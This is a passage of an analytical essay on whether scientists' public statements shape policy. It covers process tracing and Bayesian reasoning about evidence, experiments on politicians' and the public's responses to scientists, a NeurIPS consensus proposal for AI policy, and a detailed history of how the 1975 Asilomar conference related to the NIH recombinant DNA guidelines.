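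This is a serious objection to much of the research, but not to every use of the theory. The theory can't fail if we only look for a window after finding a new policy. But we can first date the window from independent evidence, such as an election or an accident, and then ask what happened to the statement. We can also check whether the proposal was already in writing by that date.

Haas and Kingdon would both expect a shock to be followed by consultation with experts and then a new policy, so many cases will fit both theories. Cases that lack a shock or expert agreement are more useful for choosing between them. Suppose experts agree about a danger and some of them advise the government, but there has been no recent scare and no change in the politics. Haas leaves room for quiet progress if officials are unsure what to do, whereas Kingdon would expect the proposal to wait. If experts are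 instead disagreeing in public while a legislature alarmed by an accident has a drafted bill ready, Kingdon would expect the bill to have a good chance of passing. Haas would expect the outcome to depend on the politicians' own interests, with the experts' statement making little difference.

### What climate scientists think of their own influence

Another way to learn about influence is to ask the scientists. Stoutenborough and colleagues identified 929 US-based authors who had published on climate change in 13 leading journals between 1995 and 2004. Between March and September 2005, they got answers from 514 of them (55%).

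They asked each scientist to rate, from 0 to 10, the working relationship between climate scientists and policymakers, and the role scientists had played in turning climate change from a scientific issue into a public policy issue. Ratings of the relationship clustered toward the low end, with only one person giving it a 9, while ratings of scientists' role clustered toward the high end and nobody gave it a 0. So these scientists believed that scientists had helped put climate change on the policy agenda despite poor relations with policymakers.

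This combination makes sense if the public routes matter most for the agenda, because scientists can reach the press without a good relationship with any official. But the second question covers only the agenda, so a scientist could give it a 10 and still think Congress had ignored every specific request from climate scientists.

Stoutenborough and colleagues then compared the scientists who gave high ratings with those who gave low ones. Scientists whom state or local officials had contacted about climate change in the previous five years had about 1.8 times the odds of giving a higher rating, both for the relationship and for influence. Contact with federal officials had no clear association with the relationship rating. Scientists who considered Congress competent to make decisions about climate change also rated the relationship higher.

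Officials may contact scientists who already get on well with them, so more contact would not necessarily improve relations. In a related study that the paper cites, most climate scientists reported that officials rarely contacted them and that they were unlikely to contact officials first. Most potential signatories therefore probably know little at first hand about how officials use scientific advice.

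Scientists at federal agencies rated the relationship and scientists' influence no higher than others did, after adjustment for the other factors. This is only weak evidence against the idea that insiders have the most influence, because the questions were about climate scientists as a group and most agency scientists don't advise on policy.

The larger limitation is that the survey measures what scientists believe. People tend to overrate the importance of their own profession, and the respondents had no special knowledge of why politicians took up climate change. The survey also covered only one field in one country, more than twenty years ago, so it would be unwise to use the high ratings as evidence that statements work. The low ratings of the relationship are more informative because the scientists were part of it.

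### A proposal to build consensus at an AI conference

AI researchers have no equivalent of the climate panel's long process for reaching agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, build one. Bommasani argues that many institutions produce evidence about AI and that the International AI Safety Report gathers it well, but that nobody has a proper process for turning that evidence into agreed positions.

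Bommasani thinks governments' own AI summits can't do this job because their discussions are too general and too political. He contrasts the 2023 summit, where the American vice president spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", with the 2025 summit, where her successor said he had not come to talk about AI safety. NeurIPS has the scientists and the reputation, though he acknowledges that it depends heavily on AI industry funding.

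He suggests trying a standing working group that would pursue agreement throughout the year, a special track for papers that survey expert views or reconcile conflicting evidence, and conference debates with a survey of attendees before and after. Unlike a list of signatories, the survey would show how many people disagreed. He also borrows two practices from the climate panel, which discusses a question until people agree instead of voting on it and reports the remaining disagreement in standard terms.

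Bommasani expects two objections from his colleagues. The first is that policy is outside the conference's scope. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy, and that he means questions that depend on technical expertise, such as how to decide which AI models a regulation should cover. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people with opposing views of AI can still agree on better ways to measure it.

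The second reply is reasonable for measurement but weaker for the dangers that most statements on AI describe. Bommasani himself reports that critics of the climate panel say its search for consensus leads it to play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus from NeurIPS might be least informative about the risks that prompt people to write open letters.

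The climate panel involves governments from the start, which gives them a stake in the result. None of Bommasani's three trials does this, and he doesn't fully answer that difficulty. In Haas's terms, NeurIPS would supply the agreement among experts, but no officials would have asked for it. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI, which might have a closer connection with governments, but Bommasani considered its function too unclear to discuss.

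On some questions, though, demand for expert statements already exists. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and somebody has to decide what those methods are. Bommasani thinks an attempt to agree on them would also reveal gaps, such as in biosecurity, where researchers don't yet agree on any evaluation. A regulator enforcing the requirement would have a practical reason to read what the researchers agreed on.

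## How can one tell whether a statement changed policy?

Suppose a group of biologists publishes a letter in March asking for a rule, and the government adopts one in December. The letter may have worked, as its organisers will probably say, but the dates alone are weak evidence of that, because the government might have adopted the rule in December anyway.

### Why the order of events proves little

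Officials often spend a year or more drafting a rule, so if a rule appears nine months after a letter, they may well have started it before the letter came out. Convenors' timing makes this more likely, because those who hear that a ministry is about to act have a good reason to publish just beforehand. If many convenors do this, statements will tend to precede policies even if no official reads the statements.

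A single event can also cause both the statement and the policy change. A laboratory accident might alarm a health minister, who asks for a new rule the same day, and a group of scientists, who write a letter within a week. The letter comes out before the rule only because it is quicker to write.

Selection bias is another problem, because people forget most of the statements that were not followed by new rules. Suppose scientists publish 100 statements, and ten are followed by rules that would have been adopted anyway. If historians and journalists later describe nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, their readers will find that rules followed half of the statements they read about, when the true rate was 10%.

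To avoid choosing statements by their outcomes, a researcher can list them before looking at what happened next, for example by collecting every open letter on a subject that the main newspapers and journals published over ten years. The letters' success rate then needs to be compared with how often governments regulate similar technologies that nobody wrote a letter about. This comparison will overstate the letters' effect if scientists mostly write about dangers that already worry politicians.

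A statement's success can also go unnoticed. If a letter persuades a ministry to drop a bad plan before announcing it, no new rule results.

### Process tracing

Researchers can explain a single case with process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for the evidence that each step in the claimed chain should have left. If a letter changed a rule, someone with power over the rule must have learned of the letter, directly or through others. The letter must then have changed what that person wanted or thought possible, and a draft of the rule must have changed as a result. Strong evidence for the first step alone shows only that the letter got attention.

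The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the standard tests. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't prove much. For instance, if a letter was the source of a provision, drafts older than the letter should not contain that provision. The claim that the June 2026 letter on DNA synthesis led to the Cotton–Klobuchar bill fails such a test, because the bill is older than the letter.

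A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a minister's note telling her staff to put the letter's third demand into the bill. Finding the note nearly settles the matter, but not finding it proves little, because most ministers don't write such notes and archives lose many of those that exist. Van Evera also described straw-in-the-wind evidence, which only slightly favours one side, and evidence, rare in politics, that settles the question whichever way it turns out.

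A claim that a statement changed policy also has to specify what changed. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a private letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. Roosevelt received it in October and replied that he had found it important enough to convene a board. His reply is strong evidence that the letter put the subject on the government's agenda. But the board obtained only $6,000 for its first experiments, and Roosevelt did not approve a much larger effort until October 1941, after a British scientific committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The stronger claim that Einstein's letter produced the bomb would have to account for the slow progress in those two years.

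Several kinds of evidence are worth looking for in any case:

- Copied wording: an unusual phrase, a numerical threshold or even a mistake that appears in both texts is better evidence than a shared idea. Both texts may have taken it from an older report, however, so somebody has to check.
- Officials' papers, such as minutes, emails and briefing notes. They record what people thought before anyone had a reason to tidy up the story. American agencies also publish explanations with their regulations, and these sometimes say which outside comments led to a change.
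- Testimony from the people who drafted the policy. They know things that no document records, but an official may politely credit famous scientists with a decision she made on other grounds. Convenors have to impress their funders, so their accounts deserve more suspicion.
- Dates of earlier drafts. A provision that first appears a month after the statement could still have another source, but one that appears a month before could only have come from the statement if officials had seen it early.
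- A comparable country without the statement. If it adopted the same rule at the same time, the statement was probably unnecessary.

Comparison with another country would be useful, but it is hard to make for expert statements because scientists in both countries read the same journals and governments copy each other's rules. If British officials adopt a rule after reading a letter addressed to Congress, Britain will appear to have adopted it without the letter's influence.

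### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why a smoking gun is stronger evidence than good timing. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, we give a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a statement was decisive, meaning that the government would not have adopted the rule without it.

We then learn that a rule arrived within a year. Suppose that this had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, since the ministry might have been about to act anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the claim becomes:

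(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.31

In a hypothetical set of 100 such cases, the statement was decisive in 20, and a rule followed within a year in 18 of those. A rule also followed within a year in 40 of the 80 cases where the statement was not decisive. The statement was therefore decisive in 18 of the 58 cases with a quick rule.

Now suppose we start again from 0.2 but find wording copied from the statement, which has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Copied wording then appears in 12 of the 20 decisive cases and 8 of the other 80. Of these 20 cases with copied wording, 12 are decisive, so the probability of the claim rises to 0.6.

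| Evidence | Probability if the statement was decisive | Probability if it was not | Claim after finding the evidence | Claim after failing to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule within a year | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Copied wording | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If the statement was decisive, we are more likely to see a quick rule than copied wording, but a quick rule is much weaker evidence that it was decisive. The strength of evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. This ratio is 1.8 for the quick rule and 6 for the copied wording. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, call ratios between 1 and 3 weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, between 10 and 30 strong, and above 30 very strong. The last column shows why a hoop test is useful, since the probability of a claim that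 fails it falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

The result depends heavily on the least certain input, which is how often the evidence would appear even if the claim were false. Officials who have already decided on a rule may borrow a good sentence from a letter to justify it. If they do so 40% of the time rather than 10%, copied wording raises the probability of the claim only from 0.2 to 0.27. Copied wording is also much better evidence that a statement influenced a rule's wording than that the rule would not exist without the statement.

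Multiplying the ratios for the two pieces of evidence gives a probability of about 0.73. This is probably too high, because multiplying assumes that, once we know whether the statement was decisive, a quick rule makes copying no more likely, whereas officials in a hurry probably copy more.

### Experiments with politicians and activists

Process tracing rarely shows how often officials would have acted anyway. An experiment can, because people randomly assigned to receive no message show what would have happened without one. Ideally, researchers would send a real expert statement to some governments and keep it from others, but a statement has to be public to have its intended effect, so they have studied narrower questions.

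In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues tested whether politicians pay more attention to a scientist than to another politician. In April 2021, Oxford Net Zero, a research programme at the University of Oxford, invited local politicians in the United States and five European countries to a webinar on cutting emissions. The researchers randomly varied whether the invitation came from a climate scientist or a local councillor. They emailed 21,932 officials and analysed the 5,298 who opened the message, in 1,651 local governments.

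Pereira and colleagues had expected the councillor to do better than the scientist. In Europe, however, officials who heard from the scientist were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link. American officials were 4.2 points less likely to, but the standard error was about 3 points, so this could be chance. Among Americans elected on party tickets, the scientist's invitation lowered Republicans' interest by 14.7 points and Democrats' by about 7. The researchers link the American result to the politicisation of climate science. However, these subgroups are small, and the gap between the parties could also easily be chance.

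The extra interest in Europe didn't lead to any measurable commitment. Nineteen days after the invitation, Oxford Net Zero emailed the officials a link to join a United Nations campaign of net-zero pledges. Across the six countries, officials who had heard from the scientist were no more likely to click on it.

This experiment differs from a test of expert statements in several ways. One scientist and one councillor sent most of the invitations, so the result may reflect those two people. They were offering a webinar rather than asking for a law, and no group of officials received an invitation without a named sender. Pereira and colleagues also had to rely on clicks, because most of the officials who registered used a different email address or had staff register for them. The experiment shows that a scientist's name can win a little attention from some politicians, and attention is the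 lowest of the five levels of influence.

Messages from voters may have more effect. Two communication researchers, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Contact raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. Supporting a bill is much closer to policy than clicking a link, but the experiment covered one bill in one state, and a state legislature has too few members for a precise estimate. Constituents can also vote a legislator out of office, which most signatories of an expert statement can't do.

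The webinar experiment gives some evidence that American politicians respond to voters. Some of its invitations included the share of local people who supported action on climate change. Including this figure made no clear difference on average. But among American officials, its effect on interest increased with local support, by about nine percentage points for every five points of support. British officials showed no such pattern.

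Convenors who appeal to the public also need readers to act. In April 2016, an American advocacy group emailed its supporters about a federal proposal to make chemical plants safer, with a button for sending comments to the government. It randomly assigned them one of three versions: the first mentioned no research, the second mentioned peer-reviewed studies, and the third also named a public health journal. About 95,000 people on its general list and 5,900 on a separate list of scientists and other technical experts opened the message.

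On the general list, 22.8% of people clicked the button when the message mentioned no research, and 23.6% did when it named the journal. Among the experts, naming the journal lowered the share who clicked from 19.7% to 15.7%. Mentioning peer-reviewed studies without naming a journal made no clear difference on either list. The experts may have found a journal's name alone unconvincing, or they may have left to read the research.

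Nobody knows how many of those who clicked went on to write a comment. The version with the journal's name also had a slightly lower open rate, perhaps because of spam filters, and if the filters affected some kinds of people more than others, the groups were not quite comparable. The experiment covered only one proposal and people who already supported one organisation. It tested whether citing science gets people to press the government, but did not test whether that pressure affects what the government does.

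### Experiments with the public

Dablander and colleagues tested whether scientists who join a protest change what the public thinks. In October 2024, 2,856 Americans read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part in it, while others mentioned no scientist among the protesters or their supporters. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests.

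Fraser's involvement made almost no difference to people's views on drilling. The data were about 39 times more likely if he had no effect than if he had one, which is very strong evidence on Dablander and colleagues' scale. Trust in environmental scientists in general didn't change either, with a ratio of about 38 in favour of no effect. The evidence was much weaker, with a ratio of 1.85, on whether people trusted Fraser himself as much when he joined the protest as when he endorsed it.

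Part of the reason may be that many readers hardly noticed Fraser. Only 29% of those who read about him mentioned a scientist endorsing or joining the protest when they summarised the article. Every version also reported what scientists say about global warming, so even the comparison group had read a scientific argument. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* notes that no version featured a scientist who stayed out of activism. The experiment therefore can't show whether people trust an activist scientist less than one who isn't an activist.

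The protest experiment is less like an expert statement than the webinar experiment in one respect, because its subjects were members of the public, who do not make policy. A single fictional scientist at a protest is also a poor stand-in for several hundred real people who sign a text. The result is a reason to doubt that scientists can easily change public opinion by publicly supporting a cause, but it is weak evidence of how a minister would respond to a detailed proposal.

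Other studies have found that scientists can lose trust by taking a side. Surveys before and after the 2017 March for Science in the United States found that liberals' attitudes toward scientists became more positive and conservatives' became more negative, though other events may have contributed. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* also found, in an experiment, that telling people about the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden lowered trust in the journal, mainly among supporters of his opponent, and raised it little or not at all among Biden's supporters. Endorsing a candidate is much more partisan than asking for a safety rule, so signing an expert statement probably reduces trust less.

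*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that the effects of such advocacy depend on who is speaking, to whom, how and in what political setting. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, the researchers found no consistent evidence that this advocacy strengthens or undermines trust in scientists or support for climate action.

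### Warnings about AI and public concern

The closest experiments on AI concern a statement's argument rather than its signatories. Critics of the 2023 statements worried that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this by showing people news headlines about AI, in experiments with 10,800 participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that narratives about existential risk increased participants' concern about catastrophes without reducing their concern about current harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but a regulator with a limited budget and staff may have to neglect one problem to work on another, even if the public cares about both.

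Real events can apparently change opinions substantially, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, a claim worded much like the 2023 sentence on extinction, rose from 93% to 96%.

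The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. People who disliked the talk may also have left without answering the second survey. Still, 60% of attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the subject may have alarmed the others, or they may have read more because they were already alarmed. If newcomers are generally easier to persuade, a statement should influence a politician who has never thought about AI risk more than it influences the specialist in her ministry who will draft the rule.

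## Did the 1975 Asilomar conference shape the rules for genetic engineering?

The Asilomar conference may explain what the US guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments contained, but it can't be why the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took up the subject. The NIH, the main funder of American biomedical research, set up a committee to devise guidelines in October 1974. Biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss recombinant DNA four months later, in February 1975, and the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The conference is still the usual example of scientists writing rules for their own field and a government adopting them.

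### From one experiment to a moratorium

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to bacterial DNA. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts that one of Berg's students described the plan during a course. Robert Pollack, a teacher there, phoned Berg to tell him how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

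Berg's method was so difficult that few laboratories could have repeated his work. At the 1973 Gordon conference, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter. In response, the Academy formed a committee chaired by Berg.

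In a July 1974 letter, Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment, and to think carefully before starting a third. They also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and devise guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated a risk and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

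### How the conference reached agreement

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Its organisers mostly invited people who used the new technique or planned to, along with some experts on the hazards. In their report on the conference, Berg and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, the lawyer Harold Green recalls being one of five invited non-scientists, presumably not counting the press.

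Small groups of specialists had met beforehand to draft working papers proposing safety rules. On the last evening, several speakers discussed law and ethics. One was Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking for a place on the programme. He explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. Grace reports that the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

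The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. They doubted that the participants would reach a consensus, so they planned to present the text as their own without a vote, but the participants insisted on voting. In the final session the participants debated the text section by section, suggested changes, and voted on the amended proposals by show of hands. The overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions.

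Three well-known scientists voted against the organisers' document: James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA, and the geneticists Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. Watson and Cohen had signed the letter asking for the moratorium seven months earlier, but Watson had since turned against any regulation. Cohen disliked the atmosphere of the meeting and said that people who disagreed were afraid to say so. His complaint is hard to check, but the vote was by show of hands, so everybody could see who disagreed. That matters less to Nobel laureates like Watson and Lederberg than to a young researcher who will soon need a job, so a secret ballot would have been better evidence of agreement.

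The participants also never voted on the text that was published. The organisers redrafted it after the meeting to reflect the votes and some written comments, and a few participants were unhappy with how much it had changed. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, but the organisers would not publish its views at length beside them. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy called *Genetic Alchemy*, suggests that the organisers feared an appearance of disagreement would encourage outsiders to take control. The vote is good evidence that most participants wanted to resume work under safeguards, but weaker evidence that they agreed with each of the published rules.

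### Matching precautions to risk

The main principle they agreed on was that containment should match an experiment's estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, for example with safety cabinets and air locks. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria that can't survive outside the lab, and vectors (the pieces of DNA that carry a new gene into a cell) that can grow only in particular hosts. If a bacterium escapes through a torn glove, biological containment may still stop it from spreading.

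The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorts experiments into four levels of risk: minimal, low, moderate and high. At the minimal level, researchers wear laboratory coats and don't eat or smoke at the bench. At the high level, they work behind air locks, shower on leaving, and use only hosts and vectors that have passed rigorous tests.

Inserting random pieces of mammalian DNA into bacteria would require moderate containment and a weakened host, because the DNA might contain hidden viruses that can infect people. Random DNA from a frog would normally need only low containment. Once researchers knew what a piece of mammalian DNA contained, they could relax the precautions. The organisers admitted that estimates of risk would be intuitive at first and expected to revise them. They also listed some experiments that nobody should do yet in any facility,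 such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The NIH kept this approach but separated the two kinds of containment. Its 1976 guidelines gave each type of experiment one level of physical containment and one of biological containment (Talbot 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a specially built one for the most dangerous organisms. The biological levels for work with *E. coli* ran from EK1 to EK3. With two scales, researchers could sometimes use a less thoroughly tested host if they worked in a more secure laboratory.

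| | Asilomar statement, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical containment | Four levels, from minimal to high risk | Four levels, from P1 to P4 |
| Biological containment | Part of the same four levels | A separate scale, from EK1 to EK3 |
| Random primate DNA in bacteria | Moderate level with a weakened host | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Cultures of more than 10 litres that make harmful products | Defer | Prohibited |
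| Deliberate release into the environment | No rule | Prohibited |
| Who must comply | Nobody; a guide until national codes exist | NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors |

The 10-litre limit appears in both texts, so the NIH probably took it from the Asilomar statement. But the Asilomar recommendations would have permitted research under less strict conditions than the NIH guidelines, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the US government's official journal.

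### Tracing the influence of the letter and the conference

Judging by process tracing, the 1974 letter set the agenda of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH set up its committee on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the letter. According to the NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), the committee's official task included developing procedures to "minimize the spread of such molecules within human and other populations". Those words come directly from the letter, so officials were very likely working from it.

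There is a better case that the conference shaped the content of the guidelines. The NIH committee first met immediately after Asilomar and advised the NIH to follow the conference's recommendations until the committee had written more specific rules. This is strong evidence that the conference affected policy, at least for the next 16 months. The Congressional Research Service (1982) later described the final guidelines as a formal version of the Asilomar report.

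However, Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, credited the guidelines to a year and a half of intensive work by the NIH committee. A subcommittee wrote the first draft, and the full committee revised it in July 1975. Many scientists then wrote in to criticise it, most because they thought it too lax, so a second subcommittee rewrote it. In December the committee compared all three versions line by line and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he wanted a public hearing when the committee's chairman phoned him with the news. He held it in February 1976. Afterwards the NIH added more administrative structure and changed some "shoulds" to "shalls". The conference seems to have supplied the framework, and the committee much of the detail.

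It is harder to tell what the NIH would have done without the conference, because many of the same people were involved in both. Singer headed a laboratory section at the NIH while organising Asilomar, and the NIH helped pay for the meeting. David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the first draft of the NIH guidelines. Roy Curtiss and Stanley Falkow helped write a working paper for Asilomar and sat on the NIH committee.

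If these scientists had gone straight to the NIH in the autumn of 1974, they would probably have proposed something similar. They already had models to work from, since the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, classed tumour viruses by risk. Without the conference, they could not have pointed to the public agreement of more than a hundred colleagues. That agreement probably made it easier for the NIH to impose costly rules on people who had seen no one harmed.

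Fredrickson writes that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary rules from Asilomar were losing their hold on scientists. He therefore issued the NIH guidelines without waiting for an environmental review that could have taken years. The guidelines were binding because a laboratory that ignored them could lose its NIH funding. Companies without NIH funding were free to ignore them, but David Baltimore, another of the conference's organisers, told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed. In 1977 it emerged that university researchers had broken the guidelines at the University of California, San Francisco, by using a vector before the NIH had certified it.

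### Britain's inquiries and the failed bills in Congress

Britain gives some idea of what might have happened without the conference. After the 1974 letter, the British government's advisers on research funding appointed a working party under the botanist Eric Ashby. Its report, presented to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, concluded that proper containment could control the hazards. A second working party proposed a code of practice in 1976, and the national Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group then began advising on individual experiments. Fredrickson contrasts the long American rulebook with the British preference for a few minimum rules that could develop case by case.

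So British scientists didn't need the conference to arrive at its main idea. They may even have influenced the conference, because the biologist Sydney Brenner gave Ashby's group evidence about weakened bacteria before he helped to organise Asilomar. But we can't tell from the British case what would have happened without the 1974 letter, since Britain's inquiry was a response to it. The comparison gives us more reason to think the letter mattered, but less reason to think the conference was necessary.

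In the United States, the main gap in the guidelines was that they didn't cover private research. In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the rules to everyone. The federal research agencies agreed to apply them to work they funded, but a committee of the agencies concluded that covering all research would require a new law. Some cities acted without waiting for one. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of the research, then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

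Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and none became law. Fredrickson recalls that in February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including heavy penalties. Two weeks later, an acrimonious forum at the National Academy of Sciences ended their remaining indifference. Scientists and their organisations then appealed strongly to Congress, and legislators lost their enthusiasm for the bills. Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products also reduced interest in a ban. The guidelines probably helped to defeat the bills too, because opponents could argue that a working system was already in place. If so, scientists influenced policy at this stage by preventing a binding rule.

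### Criticisms of the conference

At the opening session, Baltimore excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. Krimsky complains that the organisers considered only the hazards of experiments that the participants wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and misuse. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), writes that the conference focused "on the means, not the ends". Berg replies that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. He and Baltimore believe the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions.

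This is a reasonable defence of the agenda for a four-day meeting that had to decide whether to end a moratorium, but a weaker defence of what the organisers published. A safety cabinet doesn't stop somebody who wants to release an organism. The summary statement doesn't mention military uses, although one of the working groups had warned about them and recommended an international ban.

Another criticism is that the scientists regulated themselves to keep the government out. Grace finds that attendees as well as critics often describe this as a major motive. That motive doesn't show that the rules were too weak, because scientists who want to keep Congress away have a reason to write rules strict enough to satisfy it. A better reason for doubt is who took part. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe but that other people's might not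 be. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argues that biologists kept control of policy partly by defining the problem as a technical question of containment, which few outsiders felt able to judge.

In *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science Hurlbut (2025) thinks that Asilomar's real legacy is this model of self-regulation, not any specific rule. He thinks the model may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust. Fredrickson's account gives this some support. At the December 1977 hearing on revising the guidelines, most critics questioned the process, and fewer challenged the levels of containment. But his account also shows that scientists didn't govern alone for long. The NIH held public hearings, and in 1978 the health department added more non-scientists to the committee. A government agency that could withhold funding also turned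 the scientists' recommendations into rules, which people tend to forget when they cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves.

The third common criticism is that the precautions were unnecessary, since recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. In January 1979 the NIH exempted many experiments from its guidelines and relaxed the containment requirements for others. Grace replies that even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions, so the absence of harm doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to worry. The organisers also wrote in 1975 that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

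Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists hadn't consulted more experts on infection, who already understood how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The NIH had also not included a procedure for changing the rules, so they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. Wright is less sure that new evidence explains why the rules were relaxed. She argues that the meetings that reassured scientists dealt mainly with the narrow question of whether that one strain could cause epidemics, and that international and commercial competition added pressure to ease the rules.

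Because the research turned out to be safe, nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed. Both facts are reasons to be cautious about using Asilomar as a model for technologies whose risks are better established, even though it influenced policy more clearly than most statements have.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

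In February 2025, 300 people from six continents gathered at Asilomar for four days to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, convened the meeting, titled "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology." They invited a wider range of people than in 1975, including artists and members of civil society groups. The agenda this time included biological weapons and the use of AI in biotechnology.

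The participants drafted many separate texts, which they called entreaties, rather than trying to agree on a single statement. They revised the texts after the meeting and decided individually which ones to sign. The organisers would publish an entreaty only if it had at least 30 participants as named authors or endorsers, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 were published.

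Some of them address risks that arise where AI and biotechnology meet. MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* says Esvelt, a biologist known for warning about engineered pandemics, contributed to these, and lists mirror life and governance among the topics.

Separate texts avoid one of the problems of 1975, because nobody has to accept or reject a whole package and a dissenting group can publish its own text. But 30 people were only a tenth of those present, so an entreaty could appear even if most participants disagreed with it, and two entreaties could contradict each other.

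The broader invitation list did not satisfy everyone either. During the meeting, a group of civil society organisations and academics published an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals from the conference (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025).

When the first Asilomar conference ended, the NIH already had a committee assigned to write rules and could enforce them through its grants. This was the 1975 statement's greatest advantage, and the entreaties also lack it. They went to a library archive at Rice, where policymakers may choose to consult them.

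## Have scientists' statements influenced the ban on biological weapons?

Scientists helped bring about the ban on biological weapons, but their private advice to officials seems to have mattered more than their public statements. President Nixon renounced the weapons for the United States in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature less than three years later. By then, scientists from both sides of the Cold War had been meeting for over a decade in a network that began with a statement about nuclear war.

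### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

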